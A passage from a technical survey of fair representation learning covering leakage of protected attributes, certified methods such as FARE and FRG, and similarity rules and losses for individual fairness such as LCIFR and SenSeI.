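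so $Z$ reveals exactly as much about the group as the raw record $X$ did. Sigmoid and tanh, two common activation functions, never map two numbers to the same value. Cerrato and colleagues conclude that networks built from them cannot remove information about the group, however many layers they have and even if each layer is narrower than the one before.

As stated, the theorem's conditions are too weak, because they cover a layer's activation function but not its weights, which must also keep records apart. An encoder whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same vector and removes all information. For a finite list of records, though, almost any other choice of weights keeps them apart, so this gap seldom matters in practice. A more serious problem is that mutual information includes what can be recovered only by memorizing the dataset. If everyone in a dataset has a unique record,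 a lookup table can recover each person's group perfectly, but it can't identify the group of anyone outside the table. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may do worse on $Z$ than on $X$ even when the information is the same, because an encoder can move records from different groups so close together that they become hard to tell apart.

The theorem does not apply to networks that add randomness, round their outputs coarsely, or assign people to a fixed set of clusters. Every computer also rounds to a lesser degree, since it stores numbers with limited precision. ReLU, an activation function that turns every negative number into zero, also merges records. But when a network merges records and the features are discrete, $I(Z;S)$ can take only finitely many values. It stays flat under most small changes to the weights and occasionally jumps, so it gives training little guidance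 on how to adjust them.

To test how much this matters, Cerrato and colleagues ran eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. For each method and dataset, they made 15 random splits and tried 100 combinations of settings on each split. They then retrained the best combination at 11 fairness weights from 0 to 1 and saved the vectors from the second-to-last layer. They used AutoML as the probe, which is software that automatically tries many kinds of models and settings and keeps the best. They trained it on the training set's vectors and used it to predict the protected attribute for the test set. The experiments took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 AutoML fits, or roughly a week on four machines.

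The results largely match the theory. At high fairness weights, AutoML fell to about the level of guessing on the two variational autoencoders, which are random, and on two networks with binary units. One of the binary networks was deterministic, so rounding was enough without randomness. AutoML stayed well above guessing at many or all weights on the other four methods, which were an adversarial classifier trained with gradient reversal, a method that matches the groups by MMD, an invertible network and the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues. A version of the adversarial classifier with ReLU did not consistently remove the information either. The prototype result needs a caveat because the software library used in the tests returns the same continuous vector for a person every time instead of drawing a prototype at random.

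Cerrato and colleagues picked the settings for each method by how well it predicted the task label with the fairness weight at zero, which puts the leaky methods at a disadvantage. Adversarial training is sensitive to its settings and might hide the group better if tuned to do so. A later experiment in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* suggests that it can. A boosted-tree probe, trained on 80% of the encoded test people and scored on the rest, recovered gender from the untreated model's vectors with an area under the curve of 0.746, close to its score on the raw features. Gradient reversal lowered this to the 0.542 given earlier. The experiment used only one type of probe rather than an AutoML search, but it shows that adversarial training can bring a nonlinear probe close to chance even when that probe was not used in training.

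### Leaky representations and fair decisions

A leaky representation lets a consumer discriminate, but a particular consumer may not do so. On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier had the best trade-off between accuracy and parity of the eight methods, yet AutoML could still recover ethnicity from its vectors. Cerrato and colleagues' explanation is that when group and label are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label poorly will also tend to treat the groups alike, so a weak final layer can make a leaky representation look fair. Training a stronger classifier on the same vectors would undo the effect.

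Shkabrii and colleagues found a clearer case in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Their models predicted whether a face was labelled "attractive", with gender as the protected attribute. FairSplit cut the parity gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points, although a network could still recover gender from the fair part of the vector with a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. The final layer was linear and could make little use of gender as the encoder had represented it. High accuracy also requires some leakage when the groups' true rates of positive outcomes differ. If $Z$ revealed nothing about the group, the two groups' error rates would add up to at least the difference between those true rates. On Adult, where 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, they would add up to at least 20 points.

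Leakage is also a poor guide to whether a model relies on the attribute. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compared image classifiers trained on data that linked the attribute to the label with a baseline trained on balanced data. Linear probes recovered the attribute about equally well from both, even though the balanced model was much more accurate on its worst-served group. Vassøy and colleagues tested whether leakage tracks differences in recommendations, using a film-rating dataset of about 6,000 users and many synthetic ones. They trained classifiers to guess a user's group from the recommender model's internal vector, and separately from the list of 40 items it recommended. Models trained to hide the group recommended more similar lists to different groups, but ranking the models by how much their vectors leaked did not reliably identify those whose recommendations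 differed least.

The right test therefore depends on who will use the representation. An owner with one known classifier can measure the parity gap of its decisions directly, so the probe matters little. A producer who releases the vectors to unknown users has no decisions to measure, so the relevant quantity is leakage, which limits how large a parity gap any of their classifiers could have.

### Guarantees for every consumer

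For such a producer, a probe that finds nothing is reassuring but proves little, since another probe might have succeeded. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved a version of this for fixed checklists in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Each criterion on a checklist compares the two groups' averages of some function of the data. In the earlier example, the average of $z$ is 0 in both groups, so that criterion passes, but the average of $z^2$ is 1 in one group and 4 in the other. A producer could rescale one group to make these match too, but if the distributions still differed in shape, some other function would have different averages. The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures that vector along one direction, so the groups can pass any finite checklist and still differ in a direction it doesn't measure. A flexible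 probe searches many functions and is much stronger than a short checklist, but its sample is finite and its search is imperfect, so it can also miss a difference.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids the search by restricting the encoder. It trains a decision tree and gives everyone in the same leaf the same vector, so there are only as many representations as leaves. Counting each group's members in each leaf is then enough to find the best possible probe. Suppose a tree has three leaves, which hold 30%, 50% and 20% of the women and 20%, 50% and 30% of the men. The best probe predicts "woman" in the first leaf, "man" in the last and either in the middle. Its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12(0.3+0.5+0.3)=0.55$, so no consumer's parity gap can exceed 0.10.

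These shares come from a sample, so FARE replaces them with cautious upper limits. It uses separate parts of the data to account for uncertainty in the group sizes, the group shares in each leaf, and the average over leaves. With at least 95% probability, the resulting bound holds for every classifier, whatever the data distribution. More leaves preserve more detail but leave fewer people in each, which loosens the bound. Training chooses tree splits that separate the labels while keeping the groups mixed, and a fairness weight sets the balance between these two aims.

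Jovanović and colleagues tested one FARE encoder on Heritage Health by training 24 more classifiers on its output, half for accuracy and half to be as unfair as possible. The original classifier had a parity gap of 26.2 points, and FARE's bound was 39.1. All 24 stayed below the bound, but some of those trained only for accuracy were more unfair than the original, so a producer who measured only the original would have underestimated the possible unfairness. When they reused FARE's encoders for five new health tasks, they could always keep the measured gap within 0.20, but the guarantee was loose, with bounds from 0.48 to 0.73. On one of these tasks, FARE reached 74.4% accuracy under the 0.20 limit, compared with 78.3% for Kim and colleagues' method, which provides no certificate.

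FRG, the method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, keeps ordinary continuous vectors. In advance, the user sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the parity gap and a tolerated failure rate $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any encoder that FRG returns should keep every consumer's gap within $\varepsilon$, whatever the task.

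FRG trains a candidate encoder, a variational autoencoder, on 90% of the training data, then runs a new adversary on the reserved 10% to test it. During training, FRG requires a cautious estimate of the worst parity gap to stay below $\varepsilon$, and it gets this estimate from an adversary that it keeps updating. For the test, FRG computes an upper confidence limit on the parity gap of the new adversary's guesses, usually with Student's t-test, and passes the candidate if this limit is at most $\varepsilon$. FRG doesn't try a second candidate after a failure, because repeated tests on the same reserved data would eventually let an unfair encoder through by luck.

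The experiments compared FRG with six other methods on Adult, Heritage Health and census income data from California. Each method was trained on 20 random training sets at each limit, with $\delta=0.1$. The downstream tasks included the usual ones and an adversarial one, in which the consumer predicts the protected attribute. A real bank would have no reason to do this, but the parity gap of a good predictor of gender is close to the largest gap any bank could cause. The adversarial task also addresses a criticism by Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, that many evaluations test an encoder only on the task that guided its training, which favors encoders that discard everything else.

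FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. FARE also stayed within the limit. The other methods often met the limit on validation data but broke it on test data, and they broke it more often on the adversarial task. On Heritage Health, three of them had the best trade-off between accuracy and parity on the intended task: the adversarial encoder of Madras and colleagues, the contrastive method from *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes*, and CFAIR, which balances error rates between groups. A producer who compared encoders only on that task would have chosen one of these three, but all of them consistently broke the limit when the consumer tried to predict gender.

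FRG usually predicted better than FARE at strict limits, and FARE's bounds were often several times larger than the limit the user wanted. But FRG's guarantee rests on a stronger assumption, that the new adversary is the best possible one. If the adversary were a logistic regression, FRG would approve the encoder in the example above, whose worst gap is 32 points. In practice the adversary is a neural network, which would probably find the rule, but there is no proof that it always will. The t-test needs a large reserved sample, and both methods assume that future people resemble the sample.

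The FRG experiments also included a variant that replaces the adversary with an upper bound on mutual information. This variant needs no assumption about the best adversary, but on Adult, with a permitted gap of 0.2, the bound was so loose that the variant pushed the gap to nearly zero and lost much of its predictive power. Strict limits can also make the ordinary version's representations uninformative. With $\varepsilon=0.035$ and $\delta=0.01$ on Adult, FRG returned no encoder when its candidate selection was only slightly conservative. More conservative selection returned encoders whose area under the curve for predicting income was 0.59, and still more conservative selection lowered it to 0.50, no better than chance. Those last encoders passed the fairness test because their representations no longer carried information about anyone.

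## Deciding which people count as similar

FARE and FRG limit the parity gap, which protects groups. Individual fairness compares decisions only between similar people, so a method that protects individuals also needs to know who is similar. LCIFR takes the definition of similarity as a logical rule about the columns of a record, and its training loss penalizes an encoder that places similar people far apart. SenSeI takes it as a fair metric, a distance between people that ignores differences judged irrelevant to the task. SenSeI's penalty grows when people who are close under the metric get different predictions.

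### Rules about columns

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate their approach with this rule:

$$x' \sim x \iff x'_c = x_c \;\;\forall c\in C,\ c\neq \text{race}, \quad\text{and}\quad |x'_n-x_n|\le\alpha \;\;\forall n\in N$$

The sign ∼ means "counts as similar to" and ∀ means "for every". $C$ stands for the categorical columns, such as occupation, and $N$ for the numerical ones, such as age. Two people are similar if they match in every categorical column except race, which can take any value, and differ by at most α in every numerical column. The similarity set of $x$ contains every possible record $x'$ that satisfies this rule, whether or not such a person exists. It is usually infinite because numerical columns can vary continuously.

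Ruoss and colleagues first rescale each numerical column to mean zero and standard deviation one. An α of 0.3 therefore means 0.3 standard deviations, or about 3.95 years of age on Adult. A 40-year-old is similar to people aged about 36 to 44 whose other columns also satisfy the rule. A regulator can join comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and each comparison can use a weighted sum of columns. Squares and other nonlinear terms are not allowed because LCIFR's proofs could not represent them exactly.

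The experiments use five types of rule:

| Type | Who counts as similar | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | people whose numerical columns differ by at most α | α = 0.3 throughout |
| Categorical | people who are identical except in chosen categories | gender on Adult and German Credit, race on COMPAS, state on Communities and Crime, gender and age on Heritage Health, race and gender on Law School |
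| Categorical and noise | people who meet the noise rule, whatever their values in the chosen categories | as above |
| Conditional | people on the same side of a threshold, with a different tolerance on each side | on Adult, 2.63 years of age below 37 and 5.26 above; on Law School, 0.1694 grade points below 3.4 and 0.0847 above |
| Within-group rank | law students from different racial groups with similar grade ranks inside their own group | ranks less than 24 apart |

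The paper prints the last Law School tolerance as 0.847, but 0.2 standard deviations is 0.0847 on its own scale. Under the conditional rule, people aged 38 and 43 in Adult can count as similar, but people aged 36 and 38 cannot, because they are on opposite sides of the threshold of 37.

The noise rule also links people in chains. Someone aged 30 is similar to someone aged 33, who is similar to someone aged 36, and so on. A yes-or-no model that satisfied the rule for every possible person would therefore have to give everyone the same answer, a problem Ben-David and colleagues describe for continuous data. The categorical rule creates no chains. If only gender may change, each record has one counterpart, and a model can give different pairs different answers. LCIFR avoids the noise rule's problem by checking only the people in the test set, so a useful model can still do well if few of them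 are near its decision boundary.

The choice of rule strongly affects how fair a model appears. On Adult, Ruoss and colleagues trained a baseline without the fairness loss. They could prove equal treatment for 79.9% of test individuals under the categorical rule, but for only 47.5% under the combined rule.

### Distances that ignore some directions

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, introduced SenSR, the predecessor of SenSeI, and the kind of fair metric that both methods use. They treat each record as a vector and choose a few sensitive directions that the metric should ignore. In SenSeI's version,

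$$d(x,x') = (x-x')^\top (I-P)\,(x-x')$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ projects onto the space that the sensitive directions span. To compute $d$, take the difference between two people, remove the part that lies along the sensitive directions, and square the length of the rest. People who differ only along those directions are at distance zero. Yurochkin and colleagues call such people "comparable", since they may differ in race or gender and so aren't alike in every respect.

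On Adult, the metric ignores differences along three directions: the gender column, the race column, and the coefficient vector of a logistic regression trained to predict gender from the other columns, with a zero in the gender column's place. The predicted gender changes fastest along this third direction, so it captures proxies for gender. The same method works for an attribute with several values if the regression has one coefficient vector per value. The method needs the protected attribute for only a small part of the training data, and the classifier can be trained and used without it.

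Text needs another method because it has no gender column. *SenSeI* follows an American study in which economists tested employers for bias by sending them fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. For Bias in Bios, Yurochkin and Sun made a second version of each biography by swapping the gendered pronouns, such as "he" and "she". They encoded both versions with BERT, a language model that gives each text a vector of 768 numbers, and subtracted one vector from the other. They then used a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these differences were largest, and the metric ignores the top 25 directions.

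The reasoning behind this is a simple model of what a vector contains:

$$\varphi_i = A u_i + B v_i + e_i$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is the vector for text $i$, $u_i$ holds its sensitive attributes, $v_i$ holds the relevant ones and $e_i$ is noise. Two versions of a biography share the same $v_i$, so subtracting them cancels the relevant part and leaves mostly differences along the columns of $A$. For example, if two pronoun swaps produce the differences (2, 0.1) and (1.8, −0.1), the first singular vector is almost exactly (1, 0), so the metric gives almost no weight to the first coordinate. For Toxic Comments, Yurochkin and Sun swapped 25 identity words, so that "Some people are gay" became "Some people are straight" or "Some people are muslim". This produced several versions of each sentence, and they subtracted the average of each sentence's versions before the decomposition.

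### Three applicants under both definitions

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's gender, spending in shops that women use more than men do, and income, with the last two measured in standard deviations.

| Applicant | Gender (woman = 1) | Spending | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Jack | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Kim | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The rule lets gender vary and sets α to 0.3. Iris and Jack have nearly the same income, but their spending differs by 0.8, so the rule doesn't count them as similar. The lender could approve Jack and reject Iris because of where she shops without breaking the rule.

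If only spending helps to predict gender, the regression's direction is (0, 1, 0). The difference between Iris and Jack is (1, 0.8, 0.1), and its squared length is 1.65. Removing the gender part (1) and the spending part (0.64) leaves 0.01, so Iris and Jack are almost identical under the metric.

If women in the training data earn less than men, the regression will use income too. Suppose its direction is (0, 0.8, −0.6). Iris and Kim differ by exactly this vector, so their distance is zero, although both are women and Kim earns 0.6 standard deviations more. The metric ignores an income difference that matters for a loan, while the rule still does not count them as similar. The new direction also makes the metric worse at ignoring spending, since the distance between Iris and Jack rises from 0.01 to 0.31.

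In the Adult dataset, the relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", but LCIFR's categorical rule lets only gender vary. It therefore treats a wife as similar to a man recorded as a wife, but not to any husband. A regulator could add a clause that pairs husbands with wives, but would have to identify each such proxy for gender separately. SenSeI's regression finds these proxies automatically, but can't determine whether they are relevant.

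Yurochkin and colleagues tested this by swapping "husband" and "wife" in the records. An ordinary classifier kept the same decision for 84.8% of people and SenSR for 93.4%, although none of the three sensitive directions was a husband-or-wife direction. The metric accounts for only part of this improvement, because an ordinary classifier trained on records with the three directions removed kept the same decision for only 86.8%. That classifier's balanced accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 82.9% for the original, so on Adult the three directions contain little that the classifier needs.

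A rule can also discard relevant information if it lets the wrong column vary. On Heritage Health, the categorical rule requires the same mortality prediction for two patients who differ only in gender and age. Age would normally help predict who will die within ten years. The rule did not reduce accuracy in this case (80.7% for the baseline and 80.9% for LCIFR), perhaps because the label is actually an index of illnesses and the other columns describe medical claims.

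### Judgements, graphs and rankings

Another approach is to ask people directly. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns a similarity metric from triplet queries, in which a person compares three individuals and says which two are closer. The algorithm can tolerate some inconsistency because the Bradley–Terry model treats the answers as uncertain, though more predictable as the difference in similarity grows. Its theoretical guarantees cover how well it recovers a metric from the answers, not whether the answers are fair. In *On the Sensitivity of Individual Fairness*, He, Kang and colleagues (2024) warn that collecting judgements for each task takes a lot of work and that the judges may be biased or malicious.

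A fairness graph identifies similar people without a formula. Each person in the training data is a node, and an edge joins two people who deserve similar treatment. Ben-David and colleagues describe the graph as a proxy for a metric, and LCIFR's within-group rank rule follows the same line of work. A graph can record judgements that no simple distance would reproduce, but its edges cover only people in the training data, so they don't determine how to treat a new applicant.

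Another option is to rank people instead of measuring how similar they are. Meritocratic fairness forbids preferring a less qualified person over a more qualified one. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when two similar people get different decisions, the similarity definition doesn't identify which of them was wronged. They argue that a useful notion of individual fairness should do so, since a plaintiff in court has to show harm. A ranking can identify the wronged person, but someone still has to decide what counts as a qualification.

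### Whose view of similarity

Ben-David and colleagues object that similarity-based fairness "outsources" the question of what is fair to whoever chooses the similarity function. Ruoss and colleagues concede that even a diligent regulator may unconsciously build bias into the function.

Two of LCIFR's rules for Law School show how much the choice of similarity rule matters. The categorical rule requires the same prediction for a white and a non-white student with the same grades. The within-group rank rule requires the same prediction for students who rank equally high in their own group, even if their grades differ. The rules reflect opposing positions on affirmative action. Suppose a grade of 3.5 among white students corresponds to the same rank as 3.2 among non-white students. Under the rank rule, a white student with 3.5 must get the same prediction as a non-white student with 3.2, who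 under the categorical rule must get the same prediction as a white student with 3.2. If the grade distributions differ like this throughout, a model that obeys both rules must ignore grades.

One reply is that other fairness definitions involve similar choices. Someone has to choose the groups for demographic parity, and equalized odds requires accepting the recorded outcome as the truth. Another reply, from Dwork and colleagues, is to make the choice public so that people can dispute it. Logical rules suit this better than learned metrics, because a citizen can read "within four years of age" and disagree, whereas few people could contest a list of regression coefficients. Learning a metric from data also still involves human choices. Someone chose which words to swap and decided to keep 25 directions.

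These replies don't show that any particular definition is right. It may be most defensible to use a narrow rule, such as that changing only a person's gender should not change the decision, and to report broader rules separately. A narrow rule leaves more proxies untouched, such as the relationship column, but people with different politics can agree on it.

### When the similarity measure is wrong

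Yurochkin and colleagues compared a narrow and a broad way of choosing sensitive directions. They trained a model to classify words as positive or negative, then checked whether its scores for people's names depended on race or gender. The narrow version used the vectors of the 94 names in the test as the sensitive directions, as if an expert had listed them. The broad version used the top 50 directions from a list of about 11,000 New York City baby names, and only 32 of those names were in the test. They also compared the scores of "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food", a comparison neither version was designed for.

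| Model | Gap between races | Gap between genders | Gap between cuisines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| SenSR, expert's names | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| SenSR, baby names | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The model trained with the expert's list did better on the names in that list but much worse on food, so an auditor who tested only those names would have preferred the wrong model. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting and warn against lists that are too specific.

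They also worked out how an error in the metric affects SenSR's guarantee. The guarantee limits the gap between the worst-case loss on the training sample, measured with the learned metric, and the worst-case loss in the population, measured with the correct one. Most terms in the limit shrink as the sample grows, but one does not:

$$\frac{L\,\delta_c D^2}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}$$

Here $\delta_c$ measures the error in the metric, $D$ is the largest possible distance between two people, $L$ limits how fast the loss can change, and $\epsilon$ is how far the method may move people when searching for unfair treatment. More data reduces this term only if it improves the metric. Making $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller makes the term ten times larger. The result assumes that a correct metric exists, which critics dispute.

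He and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions change when someone tampers with the similarity scores used to train it. The training penalty adds up the squared differences between the predictions for each pair of people, weighted by how similar the pair is. The researchers changed the similarities slightly, retrained the model and recorded the largest change in any prediction. This was 0.09, 0.15 and 0.25 on three classification datasets, about mushrooms, chemicals and room occupancy respectively. Small errors in the similarities could therefore move a predicted probability by 0.25, although accuracy always fell by less than two percentage points.

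He and colleagues adjust the similarities until the results become more stable. This reduced sensitivity by over 99% on a ranking task but by only 3% to 14% on the three classification tasks. The adjustment also changes who counts as similar. They limit that change by stopping early but don't enforce a fixed bound, so a regulator using the method would have to check that the new similarities still reflected the intended rule.

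### Thresholds that move

Many methods also need a cutoff for how close two people must be to count as similar. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, join two people in a neighbourhood graph if the distance between their vectors is at most τ. Each person's unfairness score is the gap between their prediction and the average of their neighbours' predictions, with closer neighbours weighted more heavily.

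If τ is too small, many people have no neighbours and score exactly zero, so a model can look fairer because fewer people are compared. If τ is too large, the graph joins people who aren't really comparable. Zhao and Ng therefore report how many people have neighbours alongside the score. A person's score also depends on who else is in the graph, so it can change even when their own prediction doesn't. They suggest using a fixed reference population for decisions about one person at a time. Averaging can also hide problems. For example, someone with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally close neighbours at 0.1 and 0.9 scores zero.

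The tolerance for the score matters as much as τ. On Adult, Zhao and Ng found that 19.4% of people scored above a tolerance of 0.005 under SenSeI and 50.0% under SenSR. With a tolerance of 0.001, the shares were 48.1% and 67.4%. SenSeI still had fewer violations, but its advantage fell from 31 percentage points to 19.

A tolerance can also differ between the models being compared. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) examines this in multi-task learning, where one model handles several tasks and the fairness test compares its behaviour across them. The usual procedure sets each method's tolerance using the distances between that method's own representations. A method that spreads its representations further apart gets a larger tolerance, which lowers its measured unfairness even if its predictions are no more consistent.

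Suppose the test measures unfairness as the part of a method's prediction gap that exceeds the tolerance. Method A has a gap of 0.10 and a tolerance of 0.05, so its unfairness is 0.05. Method B has a gap of 0.12, but its representations are more spread out and its tolerance is 0.10, so its unfairness is 0.02 and it appears fairer than A. With a tolerance of 0.05 for both, A's unfairness is still 0.05 but B's is 0.07, so A appears fairer.

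The remedy is to choose one tolerance for each dataset from a reference validation set and use it for every method. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* also gives a condition for trusting the usual ranking: the difference between two methods at the fixed tolerance must be larger than the maximum change in their scores that the shifting tolerances could cause. In the example, the difference is 0.02 and B's tolerance moved by 0.05, so the condition fails.

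*fAux* (2022), which tests models for individual unfairness, compares tests over all possible cutoffs instead of choosing one. It uses a precision–recall curve, which shows what share of flagged cases are truly unfair and what share of unfair cases the test finds. Computing the curve requires knowing which cases are truly unfair, so the experiments use synthetic data where this is known. A regulator judging a real model would still need to choose a cutoff.

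LCIFR's certified rate is less affected by shifting tolerances, because the regulator sets α on the original columns and the final test compares decisions. An encoder can't raise the rate just by shrinking all its vectors, since the classifier can rescale them. But α is measured in standard deviations, which vary between datasets. An α of 0.3 is almost four years of age on Adult, and it would be about seven months in a dataset of students whose ages had a standard deviation of two years. To apply the same age tolerance to every dataset, a regulator would need to state it in years.

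## Training an encoder with LCIFR

Once a regulator has written a similarity rule, LCIFR trains an encoder $f$ to give similar people nearly the same representation. For each person $x$ and everyone $x'$ in that person's similarity set, the target is

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_\infty = \max_j |f_j(x)-f_j(x')| \le \delta$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the $j$-th number in the representation and δ is a tolerance that the data producer chooses. Only the largest coordinate difference counts. Suppose an encoder outputs three numbers and gives one applicant (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) and a similar applicant (0.55, 0.45, 0.88). The differences are 0.35, 0.05 and 0.02, so the distance is 0.35 and the pair misses a target of δ = 0.1. Everyone who meets the target lies in a box that extends δ either side of $f(x)$ in every coordinate, so a data consumer needs only one number to know how far apart similar people should be.

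A δ above zero matters most for rules with numerical tolerances. If δ were zero, everyone in a chain under the noise rule would need the same representation. With δ = 0.1, the people at the two ends of a ten-step chain on Adult, who differ in age by almost 40 years, can have representations up to 1.0 apart, so the encoder can still use age to some extent.

δ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the representation. An encoder could meet the target by dividing all its outputs by ten, but this would also bring people with different labels ten times closer together. A producer can detect this by comparing δ with the typical distance between such people. Ruoss and colleagues list their other training settings in detail but give no value for δ.

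### From a rule to a loss

A rule is either true or false, but gradient descent needs a number that falls gradually as the encoder improves. LCIFR translates the rule into such a number, called a loss, using a method that Fischer, Balunović and colleagues introduced in *DL2* (2019). The method replaces the comparison $t \le t'$ with $\max(t-t',0)$, adds the losses of two conditions joined by "and", and multiplies the losses of two conditions joined by "or". The loss is zero exactly when the whole rule holds.

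Earlier methods of translating logical rules into functions for training sometimes gave a zero gradient even where the rule was violated. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a rule that two numbers must both equal 1, with training starting from (0.2, 0.2). Probabilistic Soft Logic, an older system, translates the rule into $\max(x_0+x_1-1,\,0)$, which is zero at that point and stays zero under small changes, so gradient descent cannot move. The DL2 loss is $|x_0-1|+|x_1-1| = 1.6$ at the same point, and it falls as either number rises toward 1.

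LCIFR's rule is that if $x'$ is similar to $x$, the two representations are within δ. This is the same as "either $x'$ is not similar to $x$, or the representations are within δ", so DL2 multiplies two losses. LCIFR compares $x$ only with people inside the similarity set, for whom the first option is never true. The core of the fairness loss is therefore the second part:

$$\max\left(\|f(x)-f(x')\|_\infty-\delta,\; 0\right)$$

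The two applicants above are 0.35 apart, so at δ = 0.1 their fairness loss is 0.25, which a fairness weight of γ = 10 scales to 2.5. A pair 0.08 apart has no fairness loss, so training no longer pulls it together.

Because the distance is a maximum, each correction acts only on the coordinate with the largest difference. For the two applicants that is the first coordinate, and the encoder has to bring the difference there below 0.1 before the pair stops adding to the fairness loss. With 20 coordinates, several may need correcting one after another. If the fairness loss is already zero in the first few batches, the producer should suspect a mistake, because an untrained encoder would not normally satisfy the rule. Either δ is too large for the scale of the outputs, or LCIFR is comparing $x$ with the wrong people.

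### Searching for a counterexample

LCIFR can't check everyone in a similarity set, so it searches the set for someone whose representation is too far from that of $x$ and trains the encoder on that person. The search uses projected gradient descent, which was already standard for finding small changes to an image that fool a classifier. At each step, it computes how each column of the record affects the distance and changes the values slightly to increase it. It then resets any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, if an applicant's income is 0.50 and the tolerance is 0.3, the permitted range is 0.20 to 0.80, so a step that reaches 0.83 is reset to 0.80.

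LCIFR takes 25 steps of size 0.05. If every step moves a column by the full 0.05, the search can cross a range of 0.6 in 12 steps, so it has enough steps to reach either end.

The search enforces the ranges by moving values back into them instead of adding a penalty for leaving them. Fischer and colleagues explain that a penalty and the distance term would differ in size, so gradient descent would tend to reduce mainly one of them. Moving a value back into its range also takes almost no computation.

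A weak search makes the fairness loss look satisfied when it is not. Suppose an encoder's only output is the sum of ten numerical columns, each multiplied by 0.1, and similar people may differ by up to 0.3 in each column. Someone who is 0.3 higher than $x$ in every column is then encoded 0.3 away from $x$. But if similar people are picked at random, most of the differences cancel out, and about 93% of them are encoded within 0.1 of $x$. An auditor who checked δ = 0.1 with random samples would pass most comparisons, even though $x$ has a similar person at three times that distance.

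Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, measured this gap on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Their rule was that no output may change by more than 0.05 if no pixel changes by more than 0.3. A network trained without the rule satisfied it on 85.64% of random samples but on only 0.49% of the samples found by a gradient search. Training with the DL2 loss raised these figures to 98.08% and 92.38% but lowered accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96%. They used a self-adjusting search, because the ordinary version depends strongly on good settings, and ran 20 steps from each of 30 random starting points. LCIFR's published settings give the number and size of the steps but no restarts.

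LCIFR's search can also miss the worst violation, because it minimises the DL2 loss of the opposite rule, essentially $\max(\delta-\text{distance},\,0)$, which is zero for everyone beyond δ. The search can therefore stop at the first violation it finds. At δ = 0.1, it may stop at someone 0.12 away, for a training loss of 0.02, when someone else in the set is 0.35 away and would give a loss of 0.25. LCIFR repeats the search for every batch, so later searches can find what earlier ones missed, but the recorded loss can still understate the worst case. Flinkow and colleagues instead maximise $\max(\text{distance}-\delta,\,0)$, which grows with the size of the violation but is flat below δ, where many searches begin. Maximising the distance itself avoids both problems and has the same worst person as its solution.

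A producer can test the search by freezing the trained encoder and running the search again with more steps and many random starting points. If the largest distance found is noticeably greater, the search used in training was too weak. Otherwise, the encoder has passed a stronger test, but proof still requires the exact methods described in the next section.

The search also covers only points near people in the training data. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, call this local fairness, as opposed to global fairness, which covers every possible person. If the fairness loss is near zero on training people but clearly higher on new ones, the encoder has learned the target only for the people it saw. Zhang and Sun also criticise the amount of computation LCIFR needs, and the search contributes to this by adding 25 passes through the encoder to every update. Instead of searching,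 their own method starts from a network that a verifier has proved fair and randomly replaces the protected attribute during training. But it covers only rules under which similar people differ in nothing except protected attributes, so it cannot express a tolerance of four years of age.

### Columns that hold categories

DL2 was designed for numbers, but many fairness rules let a category such as race vary. LCIFR stores a category as a list of zeros with a single 1, so someone in the first of four racial groups has (1, 0, 0, 0). Giving each of these numbers a range, as for income, fails whether the range is narrow or wide. With a tolerance of 0.3, the search could reach (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), which is still mostly the first group, so it would never compare people of different races. With a tolerance of 0.9, it could reach (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which does not describe anybody.

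LCIFR instead lets each number take any value from 0 to 1 and rescales the list after every step so that it sums to 1. The search can then move gradually from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0), or to any other group. Moving all the way takes about 20 steps of 0.05, so the limit of 25 leaves only about five more.

The search passes through mixtures such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and may stop at one. Ruoss and colleagues found that this works well in practice, but mixtures can make the fairness loss too high or too low. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two numbers that encode gender, and suppose an encoder outputs $1-|a-b|$, which a single hidden layer can compute. The output is 0 for every man and every woman but 1 for a half-and-half mixture. At δ = 0.1 the fairness loss would be 0.9, even though the encoder treats real people identically. The loss can also be too low, because a search that stops at a mixture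 may never test the real group that is furthest away.

A producer can check for both errors by trying each real category in turn. If only gender may vary, one comparison per record is enough. If numerical columns may vary too, the producer can fix the category and search over the numbers alone.

Images are harder to handle because a rule about pixels cannot easily express that two photographs show similar people. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to images. It kept the aim of placing similar people close together and also trained the encoder on counterexamples.

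### Training encoder and helper together

To keep the representation useful, LCIFR trains the encoder together with a helper classifier $q$, which predicts the label $y$ from the representation and stands in for the future consumer. The two minimise

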